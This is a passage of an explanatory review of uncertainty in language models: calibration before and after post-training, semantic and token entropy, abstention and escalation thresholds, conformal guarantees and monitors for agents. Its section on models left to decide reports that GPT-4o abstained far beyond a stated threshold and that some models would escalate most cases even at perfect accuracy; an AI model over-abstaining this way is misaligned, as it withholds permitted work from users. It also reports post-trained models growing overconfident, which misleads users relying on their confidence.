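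All these scores depend on some link between a model's probabilities and the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models have this link at the level of meanings, even though pretraining only teaches them to predict tokens.

Suppose a base model gives its leading answer a total probability of 0.7 across all wordings, but on such questions that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording by 0.64 and then rescaling would lower the total to 0.6, and the part of the training loss that depends on this total would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. Pretraining minimises the loss, so it should already have made such an easy correction in a well-trained model. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss.

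The correction is easy only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, which answer it is likely to give. It can probably do this for the capital of France, but not for a problem that takes many steps to solve. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker statements and by experiments.

Training on rewards does not create the same pressure. Suppose a model is accurately graded, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. On a certain kind of question, one answer is right 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the model can't tell the cases apart. If it gives the answers in those proportions, it is calibrated and its average reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always gives the first answer, its average reward is 0.60. The reward therefore favours zero entropy, meaning complete confidence, although the model is then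 wrong 40 per cent of the time.

### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics and factual questions with a short phrase, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question.

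Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More capable base models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one lineage based on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. This fits the explanation, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

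Chain-of-thought reasoning also disrupted calibration in mathematics, but there it made the base models underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up only a modest share of the samples. The same models were calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, so mathematics itself was not the cause. Instruct models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K's school problems and overconfident on a harder set of problems.

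To test the mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Models that could learn this easily tended to be well calibrated. The test needs no answer key, because the add-on predicts the model's answers whether or not they are correct.

These experiments measured calibration, not AUROC. Even when a model is underconfident, entropy can still separate its wrong answers from its right ones if the wrong ones are more scattered.

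### How much calibration post-training removes

Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was an early and prominent example of a model losing that calibration in post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on the model as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

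The reward model may contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Leng and colleagues' finding that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. The chat format also seems to matter. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user.

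Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tracked the change across successive training stages. They measure confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort answers into ten bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. For the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the error was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. The base model was better calibrated than any of the later versions.

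Much of the lost calibration was recoverable. When Tan and colleagues let the base model score the final model's answers, the calibration error fell from 0.212 to 0.027. They then trained a linear map from the final model's activations to the base model's, which gave an error of 0.031 without running the base model on each new answer. The final model's activations therefore still carried most of the information needed for calibration. The repair was less complete for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, where the error was 0.60 with the model's own probabilities and still 0.32 with the base model's.

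Developers can also rescale the probabilities with a single temperature fitted to graded answers. This worked well on the dataset the graded answers came from, but the error for Llama 3.1 8B was on average 0.089 higher when they came from another dataset. A confidence threshold that suits one kind of question may therefore fail on another.

### Calibration and ranking after RLVR

Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after RLVR with GRPO. Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. After training, both had higher probabilities than before, and the gap between them was narrower.

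The researchers then varied the coefficient of the entropy bonus. A value of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, worsened the overconfidence and the narrowing. Values of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced both, 0.002 more so. Both problems were worse when entropy collapsed more, which suggests that preventing collapse also helps entropy keep tracking error. The evidence comes from a single base model and four settings.

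The gap can narrow without lowering the AUROC. If the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means 0.10 apart and standard deviations of 0.10, the AUROC is 0.76. If training halves only the gap, the AUROC drops to 0.64, but if it also halves the standard deviations, the AUROC stays at 0.76.

Jin and colleagues also measured entropy over the tokens of the prompt, which a system could compute before generating anything. This entropy correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the responses.

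Direct measurements of semantic entropy are more reassuring. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three instruct models with RLVR on 10,000 questions and tested them on four question sets, with 16 samples per question. The average AUROC hardly changed:

| Model | AUROC before RLVR | AUROC after RLVR | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
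|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.173 | 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.259 | 0.258 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.201 | 0.206 |

AUROC changed more on some datasets than it did on average. Llama's rose from 0.705 to 0.809 on questions like those it had trained on, but fell from 0.736 to 0.696 on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The test was also mild, because the models had already been instruction-tuned and RLVR barely changed their accuracy outside the training domain. In addition, a question counted as correct if at least half the sampled answers were right. At least half the answers to such a question must therefore agree in meaning, which limits its entropy, so part of the link between entropy and error follows from how correctness was defined.

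### Wrong answers that never vary

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct produced identical text in all ten samples for about 12 per cent of its wrong answers on SQuAD, so semantic entropy failed completely on those errors. Even so, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three instruct models on three question sets.

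They then fine-tuned the models on several wordings of each correct answer, hoping that more variety would expose uncertainty. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for LLaMA rose from 0.778 to 0.807, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.775. For Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 0.732 to 0.805, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it almost as much, to 0.803. Variety in the training answers may help, but it doesn't explain the whole improvement.

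Liu argues that repetition is a much larger problem, and that preference tuning causes it. His main measure is the share of questions for which all ten samples fall into one group. He used TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and compressed versions of small open models. Most of the comparisons between models cover its first 200 questions:

| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
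|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The difference between the two Qwen models is large and statistically clear, but Qwen is the exception. The other tuned models range from 0.5 to 5.5 per cent, and Mistral's share equals that of the Qwen base model. Something in Qwen3-14B's post-training evidently made its answers more uniform, but the table does not show that preference tuning generally has this effect.

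### What counts as the same answer

The size of the effect depends heavily on how Liu groups the answers. His main method compares spelling. It lists the pairs of adjacent characters in each answer and groups two answers together if they share at least 40 per cent of the distinct pairs in the two answers combined. This can group answers that contradict each other, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon", which share 74 per cent. It can also separate answers that agree, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which share only 15 per cent.

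| Grouping method | Questions | Share with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character pairs | 790 | 40.0% |
| Embedding similarity | 790 | 79.0% |
| Shared character pairs | 200 | 28.5% |
| Mutual entailment, three judge models | the same 200 | 6.0% to 9.0% |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Liu takes the rise from 40 to 79 per cent as a sign that the spelling method understates the problem. But mutual entailment, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, gives much lower figures than spelling. Liu attributes this to judge models that separate paraphrases, which is plausible for long answers. Yet he also used an entailment model to check 30 questions whose answers embeddings had placed in one group, and it found mutual entailment in only 19 per cent of the answer pairs.

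Liu also compared two embedding models on 50 questions. One model put all the answers to a question in a single group for 78 per cent of the questions, and the other did so for 92 per cent. The correlation between their group counts was only 0.033, which suggests that the two models give largely different measures of how varied the answers to a given question are. Liu regards the similar percentages as independent confirmation, but a warning signal has to work on individual questions.

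The paper also contradicts itself about how the threshold affects the one-group share. In the main text, the share rises from 28 to 55 per cent as the spelling rule becomes stricter, but in the appendix it falls from 59 to 28.7 per cent. The share can only fall, because a stricter rule can split groups but never merge them.

Cutting answers short also inflates the figures. Liu's main experiments stopped each answer after 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions with Qwen3-14B, the one-group share was 32 per cent at that limit, 10 per cent at 100 tokens and 8 per cent at 200. In another small test, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share from 62 to 38 per cent, so changing the sampling settings reduces the problem but does not remove it.

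### Whether DPO is the cause

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, not supervised fine-tuning. The evidence comes from Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B whose developers released a version after each stage. The one-group share was zero for the base model, 1.5 per cent (3 of 200 questions) after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 per cent (8 of 200) after DPO. Even if the three questions were all among the eight, a paired test between the two stages would give a p-value of 0.06.

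The average number of groups is a better guide because it uses every question. It fell from 9.28 to 8.63 during supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 during DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally. In the Tülu 3 line, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 during supervised fine-tuning and then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. Neither line supports the claim that DPO alone is responsible. No version of Qwen3-14B with only supervised fine-tuning is available, so the stage that caused the largest effect is unknown.

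### Liu's case for token entropy

In the Zephyr line, variety between responses held up better than token entropy after tuning, contrary to Liu's reason for recommending token entropy. He argues that tuning suppresses variety between responses but leaves much of the uncertainty within each one. Average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO, which leaves 66 per cent. Semantic entropy, with responses grouped by spelling, fell only from 2.170 to 1.897, which leaves 87 per cent.

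He also reports that on questions with one group, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.500 and token entropy 0.603. The 0.500 would be the same for any model on any dataset, because every such question has a semantic entropy of zero. All the pairs are therefore ties, and each tie counts as half.

The figure also leaves out whether a zero itself helps predict that an answer is right. Suppose 40 of 100 questions have one group, and the model gets 36 of those right but only 30 of the other 60. A score that only records whether a question has one group would have an AUROC of 0.71 over all 100 questions, even though it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within the 40. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of question, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

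The fairer comparison covers all 790 questions. Token entropy scored 0.599, against 0.548 for semantic entropy with answers grouped by spelling and 0.588 for SelfCheck, which measures how far sampled answers differ from the model's main answer. Token entropy's lead over semantic entropy is statistically significant but small. It is also fragile, since token entropy scored 0.571 when a word-overlap test graded the answers, and 0.490 for Qwen3-14B in a comparison of model sizes. In a separate test of Mistral-7B-Instruct with answers of up to 200 tokens, semantic entropy based on entailment scored 0.639.

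TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for any of these scores. Its questions target common misconceptions, and a model that has learned one may repeat it confidently. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude the benchmark from their explanation because its right answers don't follow the distribution of the training text. Liu's results show that entropy works poorly on misconceptions, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary factual questions.

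### Entropy on school mathematics

Token entropy tracked errors better on GSM8K, where Qwen3-14B solved 84.4 per cent of 500 problems. The highest token entropy in each response separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.724. Answering only the half of the problems where this value was lowest would have raised accuracy to 93.2 per cent.

Response length was a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.849. Answering only the half of the questions with the shortest responses gave 96.0 per cent accuracy. Adding entropy to length improved the AUROC by only 0.002. Liu prefers entropy because length did not predict errors on TruthfulQA, but a developer who only wants to filter mathematics answers would do better with length.

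Accuracy also stops improving before the lowest entropies. The half of the problems with the lowest entropy produced 17 errors in 250 answers, and 12 of those errors were in the lowest 30 per cent (150 answers, 92.0 per cent accuracy). A stricter threshold would therefore have discarded right answers without making the rest more reliable.

### Liu's cascade of checks

Because no single score covers every kind of error, Liu proposes a cascade of up to five checks, starting with the cheapest:

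1. token entropy;
2. whether the question resembles other known questions;
3. whether it depends on facts newer than the training data;
4. whether it connects things that have no recorded link;
5. whether outside text supports the answer.

Each check flags the answer if its score is high and accepts it if its score is low. An answer with a score in between goes to the next check, and the scores add up across checks.

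On 401 TruthfulQA questions, a cascade of the first two checks matched running both every time, and it skipped the second check for about 57 per cent of the questions. However, both methods barely beat guessing, with AUROCs of 0.538 and 0.532. A version with three checks reached 0.601, against 0.586 for token entropy alone. When the three-check version declined the half of the questions with the highest scores, accuracy on the rest rose from 55.1 to 61.0 per cent. The gain on GSM8K came from token entropy alone, so it is not evidence for the cascade.

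The check against outside text was the most useful complement, with an AUROC of 0.678 on the kinds of question where token entropy failed. But Liu compared the answers with the benchmark's reference answers, which a deployed system would not have. The order of the checks is also a problem, because a wrong answer with very low token entropy counts as safe at the first check and never reaches the outside-text check, which is the most likely to expose it.

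### What the results imply for larger models

Liu suggests that token entropy becomes less informative as models grow. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.622 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.537 for Qwen3-4B and 0.490 for Qwen3-14B. Because the Llama model belongs to a different family, only the two Qwen3 results compare sizes within one family. Farquhar and colleagues found no such decline for semantic entropy in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

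Calibration error may fall as models get larger without their mistakes becoming easier to find. Tan and colleagues found that the calibration error of tuned Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that an overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate. If a model is fully confident in every answer, its confidence cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong, yet its calibration error falls from 0.40 to 0.05 as its accuracy rises from 60 to 95 per cent.

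These experiments don't establish whether entropy still tracks error in the largest current models. Those models usually reason before they answer, and the argument for calibration doesn't apply in that setting, even to base models. Their training recipes also differ, and in Liu's results the differences between recipes are larger than any clear effect of model size.

Liu advises operators to sample ten answers per question and to distrust semantic entropy if the answers fall into a single group for more than 5 per cent of questions. But a model that knows the answers would also exceed this cutoff. A perfect model would give one group for every question with a single right answer, and a larger model should come closer to this because it knows more. To tell knowledge from repeated error, an operator needs to take a sample of graded questions from the intended use and count how many of the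 answers that never vary are wrong.

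## Abstaining or calling a human when entropy is high

Operators can use entropy to decide which cases a model should handle alone. In the other cases, the system can abstain (decline to answer) or escalate (pass the case to a person or a stronger model). Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) list three reasons to abstain in their survey *Know Your Limits*: nobody could answer the question as posed, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would conflict with human values. Entropy mainly helps with the second. It can be low in the third case, because a model can be quite certain how to answer a dangerous request.

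Whether a model should answer, abstain or call a human depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how much work a review takes. Entropy does not directly measure the chance of error, so operators have to fit an entropy threshold on cases with known answers.

### Weighing errors against reviews

Suppose a wrong answer costs $20 and a reliable human review costs $2. If the model has a chance e of being wrong, acting on its answer costs $20e on average, so a review is cheaper when e is above 0.1.

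DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, write the same rule in terms of p, the chance of being right. The system should escalate when

p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error),

which is 0.9 here. They prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the estimates of p are calibrated. A constant bias moves the effective threshold. If a model overestimates p by 0.05, the system acts on every answer with a true p above 0.85, including some that it should have escalated.

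Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, uses scores instead of costs. A right answer earns +1, a wrong one loses λ, and an abstention scores 0. The expected score from answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The thresholds are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for λ of 1, 4 and 9. The penalties of 20 for a wrong answer and 2 for a review correspond to a λ of 9. With a right answer scored as 0, adding 2 to each score and then halving it turns 0, −20 and −2 into +1, −9 and 0, without changing which choice is best.

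The rule doesn't require an exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a threshold of 0.8 leads to the same decision whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A score that only ranks cases correctly is therefore enough, provided the operator knows where in the ranking p crosses the threshold.

### Why entropy is not the chance of error

Two answers can be equally likely to be right even though the model's entropy differs between them. Suppose a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and its top answer has a probability of 0.9. If one other answer has the remaining 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If ten other answers have 0.01 each, it is 0.56 nats. The chance of error is 10 per cent in both cases, but a system with a threshold of 0.4 nats would accept the top answer in the first case and send the second case to a human.

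Distributions with the same entropy can also have different chances of error. Two answers with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 have an entropy of 0.56 nats too, but the top answer is wrong 25 per cent of the time. Overconfidence after post-training makes entropy an even less direct guide to the chance of error.

### Fitting a threshold

To fit a threshold, an operator collects questions like those the system will face, grades the model's answers and sorts them by entropy. Each possible threshold then gives two figures. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose the model gets 50 of 200 questions wrong, errors cost 20, reviews cost 2, and reviewers correct every error they receive:

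| Highest entropy answered | Answers | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 60 | 2 | 30% | 3.3% | 320 |
| 0.3 nats | 100 | 5 | 50% | 5.0% | 300 |
| 0.5 nats | 140 | 14 | 70% | 10.0% | 400 |
| 0.8 nats | 170 | 28 | 85% | 16.5% | 620 |
| No limit | 200 | 50 | 100% | 25.0% | 1,000 |

An operator who wants at most 10 per cent errors among the answers would choose 0.5 nats, the highest threshold that meets the target, while one who wants the lowest cost would choose 0.3. The choices differ because selective risk is an average over all answers, whereas Chow's rule applies to each case separately. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 40 answers, nine of them wrong. At that error rate, 22.5 per cent, human review would cost less than letting the model answer, but the more accurate answers at lower entropies keep the average at 10 per cent.

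Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. In this example it starts near 3 per cent on the left, where the system answers few questions, and climbs to 25 per cent on the right, where it answers all of them. If entropy carried no information about errors, the curve would be roughly flat at 25 per cent. With a perfect uncertainty score, all 150 right answers would come first, so the curve would stay at zero up to 75 per cent coverage and then rise.

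Operators can also convert entropy into an estimate of p with isotonic regression, which fits the graded cases with a curve that never changes direction. They can then apply Chow's threshold directly to that estimate and adjust it when the costs change, without fitting a new threshold.

Either method depends on having suitable cases and grading them well. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, warns that the right threshold often differs between domains. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) studies models that write database queries and finds that the way researchers grade the queries determines the fitted system's reported error rate. If the grading is too lenient, the system will appear to meet a target that it misses.

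### How well fitted thresholds meet their targets

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure on four models with three to eight billion parameters. They drew questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (open-ended medical questions). For each model and dataset, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for fitting the threshold and 150 for testing.

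One study compared three entropy-based scores: the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, semantic entropy from ten samples, and a semantic entropy probe. The researchers also trained a probe to predict whether the answer will be right, as Farquhar and colleagues had. This correctness probe uses the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, so the system can abstain before it generates anything. A small regression model then combined the correctness probe's output with each entropy-based score.

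The results on TriviaQA varied considerably between models. The last two columns show the average gap, in percentage points, between the target error rate and the actual one on the test questions, for targets from 5 to 30 per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, correctness probe | AUROC, both | Gap, semantic entropy | Gap, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
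| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 21.5 | 5.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Qwen gave many answers with a semantic entropy of zero, and some of them were wrong, so no entropy threshold can separate the wrong ones from the correct ones. If 200 answers have zero entropy and 30 of them are wrong, the system can either answer all 200 with a 15 per cent error rate or answer nothing. Phillips and colleagues call this lower limit a risk floor. The correctness probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Adding the probe raised Qwen's AUROC, but the fitted thresholds then missed their targets by more. Better ranking across all questions therefore doesn't ensure better control of the error rate.

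Strict error targets were especially hard to meet with Ministral on BioASQ. Entropy-based scores could not bring its error rate below 15 per cent unless the system declined nearly every question, and the actual error rate stayed well above strict targets. Combined scores followed the targets more closely, but across all targets, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the average gap between target and actual error rates only from 7.1 to 6.1 points.

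Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps. Averaging their AUROC figures over the four models shows that this depends on the score it joins:

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| With correctness probe | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| With correctness probe | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
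| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| With correctness probe | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 |
| Correctness probe alone | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

The probe improved both low-compute scores on all three datasets. It improved full semantic entropy only on TriviaQA, and in only five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gap between target and actual error rates also shrank in only five of the 12. These results support using the probe as a low-compute alternative to sampling ten answers more than they support using it to improve semantic entropy. Training the probe requires several hundred graded questions.

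The small samples limit all these comparisons. If a system answers 60 of the 150 test questions, one error changes its selective risk by 1.7 points. On MedicalQA the models answered only 17 to 23 per cent of questions correctly, and every method had large average gaps. Some of those gaps arise because the calculation uses the model's overall error rate when a system abstains on every question.

### Conformal guarantees

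Phillips and colleagues chose thresholds that met the target on past cases, with no formal assurance about new ones. Conformal prediction provides such an assurance by returning a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure for n graded cases and an accepted error rate α:

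1. Give each graded case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new case, keep every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 graded cases and an α of 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set for a new question keeps every answer with a probability of 0.15 or more. For answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps the first two. If the new case comes from the same source as the graded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all the scores. The probability that its score is at or below q, and so that the set contains the right answer, is therefore at least 90 per cent.

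The argument requires the new case and the graded cases to be independent draws from the same distribution, but it doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. The guarantee holds only on average, so a system could cover 98 per cent of easy questions and 70 per cent of hard ones and still meet a 90 per cent target overall.

The procedure also cannot make a weak score informative. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are still valid but useless. With five possible answers and a 90 per cent target, such sets would keep about 4.5 answers on average.

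A set of answers is also less useful when the system has to return one answer or abstain, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes. Related methods therefore guarantee the selective risk itself. *COIN* (2025) fits the threshold with an upper confidence bound on the error rate, instead of the rate observed in the graded sample. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives one such bound:

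observed risk + √[ ln(2/δ) / (2n) ],

where n is the number of graded cases that the system would answer and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. In the example with 200 questions, a threshold of 0.3 nats gave five errors in 100 answers. With δ at 0.1, the bound is 17 per cent, so those cases cannot guarantee a 10 per cent error rate. It would take about 600 answers with the same observed risk. Tighter bounds exist, but even the best one in Kotte's experiments certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target at strict targets.

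Much of the difficulty comes from the models' error rates. If a model is wrong with probability μ and the target is α, any valid method must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the cases, because even a perfect score has to remove that many errors. For an error rate of 25 per cent and a target of 10 per cent, the minimum is 17 per cent. For NQ-Open, where Kotte's models were wrong 80 per cent of the time on average, it is 78 per cent. A real score discards right answers as well, so actual abstention is higher. With an uninformative score, the only valid rule is to abstain every time.

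The guarantee can fail when the questions change. When Kotte fitted thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, 14 of 16 transfers missed the target. A new round of post-training also changes the scores, so operators need to refit the threshold after each update.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model gives each option a probability, and the conformal procedure keeps the plausible ones. The robot acts if only one option remains and otherwise asks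 a person to choose.

Asking works here because much of the uncertainty is about what the person wants. The robot can find out which bowl its user had in mind by asking a short question, but not from more training data.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues give each sequence one score, based on the step where the right action had the lowest probability. This extends the guarantee from single actions to complete plans. Grading 400 sequences took about four hours. In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food, they set a target success rate of 75 per cent. The robot completed 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. However, it asked for help on 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. An uncalibrated method with similar success asked on 72 per cent of steps and in every trial.

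When a model's confidence scores were less reliable, the robot needed more human help to meet the same target. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85 per cent, the robot met the target with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5. It asked for help in 67 per cent of cases with PaLM-2L and in 86 per cent with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of their content.

The guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly and that the robot can carry out the action. More recent methods address other weaknesses. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planning model to produce smaller sets and reports substantially fewer requests for help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It fits the threshold for requesting help on complete task runs, so the measured risk includes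 the effects of early mistakes on later steps.

### Leaving the decision to the model

An operator could instead state the penalties in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Models follow such instructions poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions even though the stated confidence threshold was only 10 per cent. It also cites other work which found that offering an "I don't know" option can affect abstention more than the size of the penalty does.

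DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the escalation thresholds that eight models apply when nobody tells them the costs. The models predicted outcomes such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and each prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

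This implicit threshold was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 81 per cent for the largest Qwen3.5 model and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100 per cent, so according to the fitted line they would escalate most cases even with perfect accuracy. Two systems with equally accurate predictions could therefore give reviewers very different amounts of work. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

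The researchers then told some models that an error carried four times the penalty of a review, which makes 75 per cent the right threshold. Qwen3.5-9B made the choice with the lower penalty in 62.0 per cent of cases without this information and 63.9 per cent with it. When it also reasoned at length before choosing, the figure rose to 78.8 per cent. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent with both changes. Having software apply a threshold to a measured score avoids this variation, though the threshold still needs fitting.

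### Agents that act over many steps

An agent can make a mistake early in a task that affects everything it does later, so a check on the final answer may come too late. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system that reads token entropy or a similar signal at each step and updates its estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed. When the estimate falls below a threshold, a stronger agent takes over with a summary of the work so far. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* recommends measuring uncertainty at important decision points, such as the first token of a new line of code.

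Checking uncertainty at every step makes escalation more frequent. If a threshold flags 5 per cent of steps and the flags are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64 per cent of 20-step tasks. *LEASH* (2026), a method for agents that operate computers, therefore sets its threshold from the highest uncertainty score in each past task. If the operator wants to escalate 20 per cent of tasks, the threshold is the value that the highest score exceeded in 20 per cent of past tasks. A separate check before the first action catches tasks that look too hard from the start.

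Calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole task. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right 60 per cent of the time, but if the errors are related, the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. The researchers argue that a system should intervene where doing so would change the outcome, which isn't always where failure is most likely.

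*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applied Chow's rule to agents that query a hospital database. Its monitor, Sentinel, is mainly a pair of small text classifiers that read the agent's reasoning, queries and results. Sentinel can refuse a question at the start, stop the agent midway or withhold the final answer. Correctly refusing an unanswerable question scores +1, and the other scores follow Chow's rule.

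With λ at 1, Sentinel reduced the GPT-4o agent's coverage from 84 to 55 per cent, while the accuracy of the delivered answers rose from 54 to 69 per cent and the average score from 0.08 to 0.24. With λ at 9, the agent scored −3.02 without a monitor. Sentinel withheld almost everything and scored 0.03, the same as refusing every question. The monitor prevented a large loss, but the agent was too unreliable to be useful at those stakes.

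### Review load and what reviewers catch

The threshold also determines how many answers reviewers must check. In the example with 200 questions, the cheapest threshold, 0.3 nats, sends them 100 answers. If they have time for only 60, the operator has to raise the threshold to 0.5 nats and accept 14 unreviewed errors instead of five. If entropy falls after post-training and the operator leaves the threshold unchanged, the effect is similar to raising it.

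Human review is worthwhile only if reviewers correct the errors sent to them. The calculations so far and the guarantee for robots both assume that they always do. Two studies with people give reason to doubt this, although the researchers chose the tasks themselves and did not select cases by entropy.

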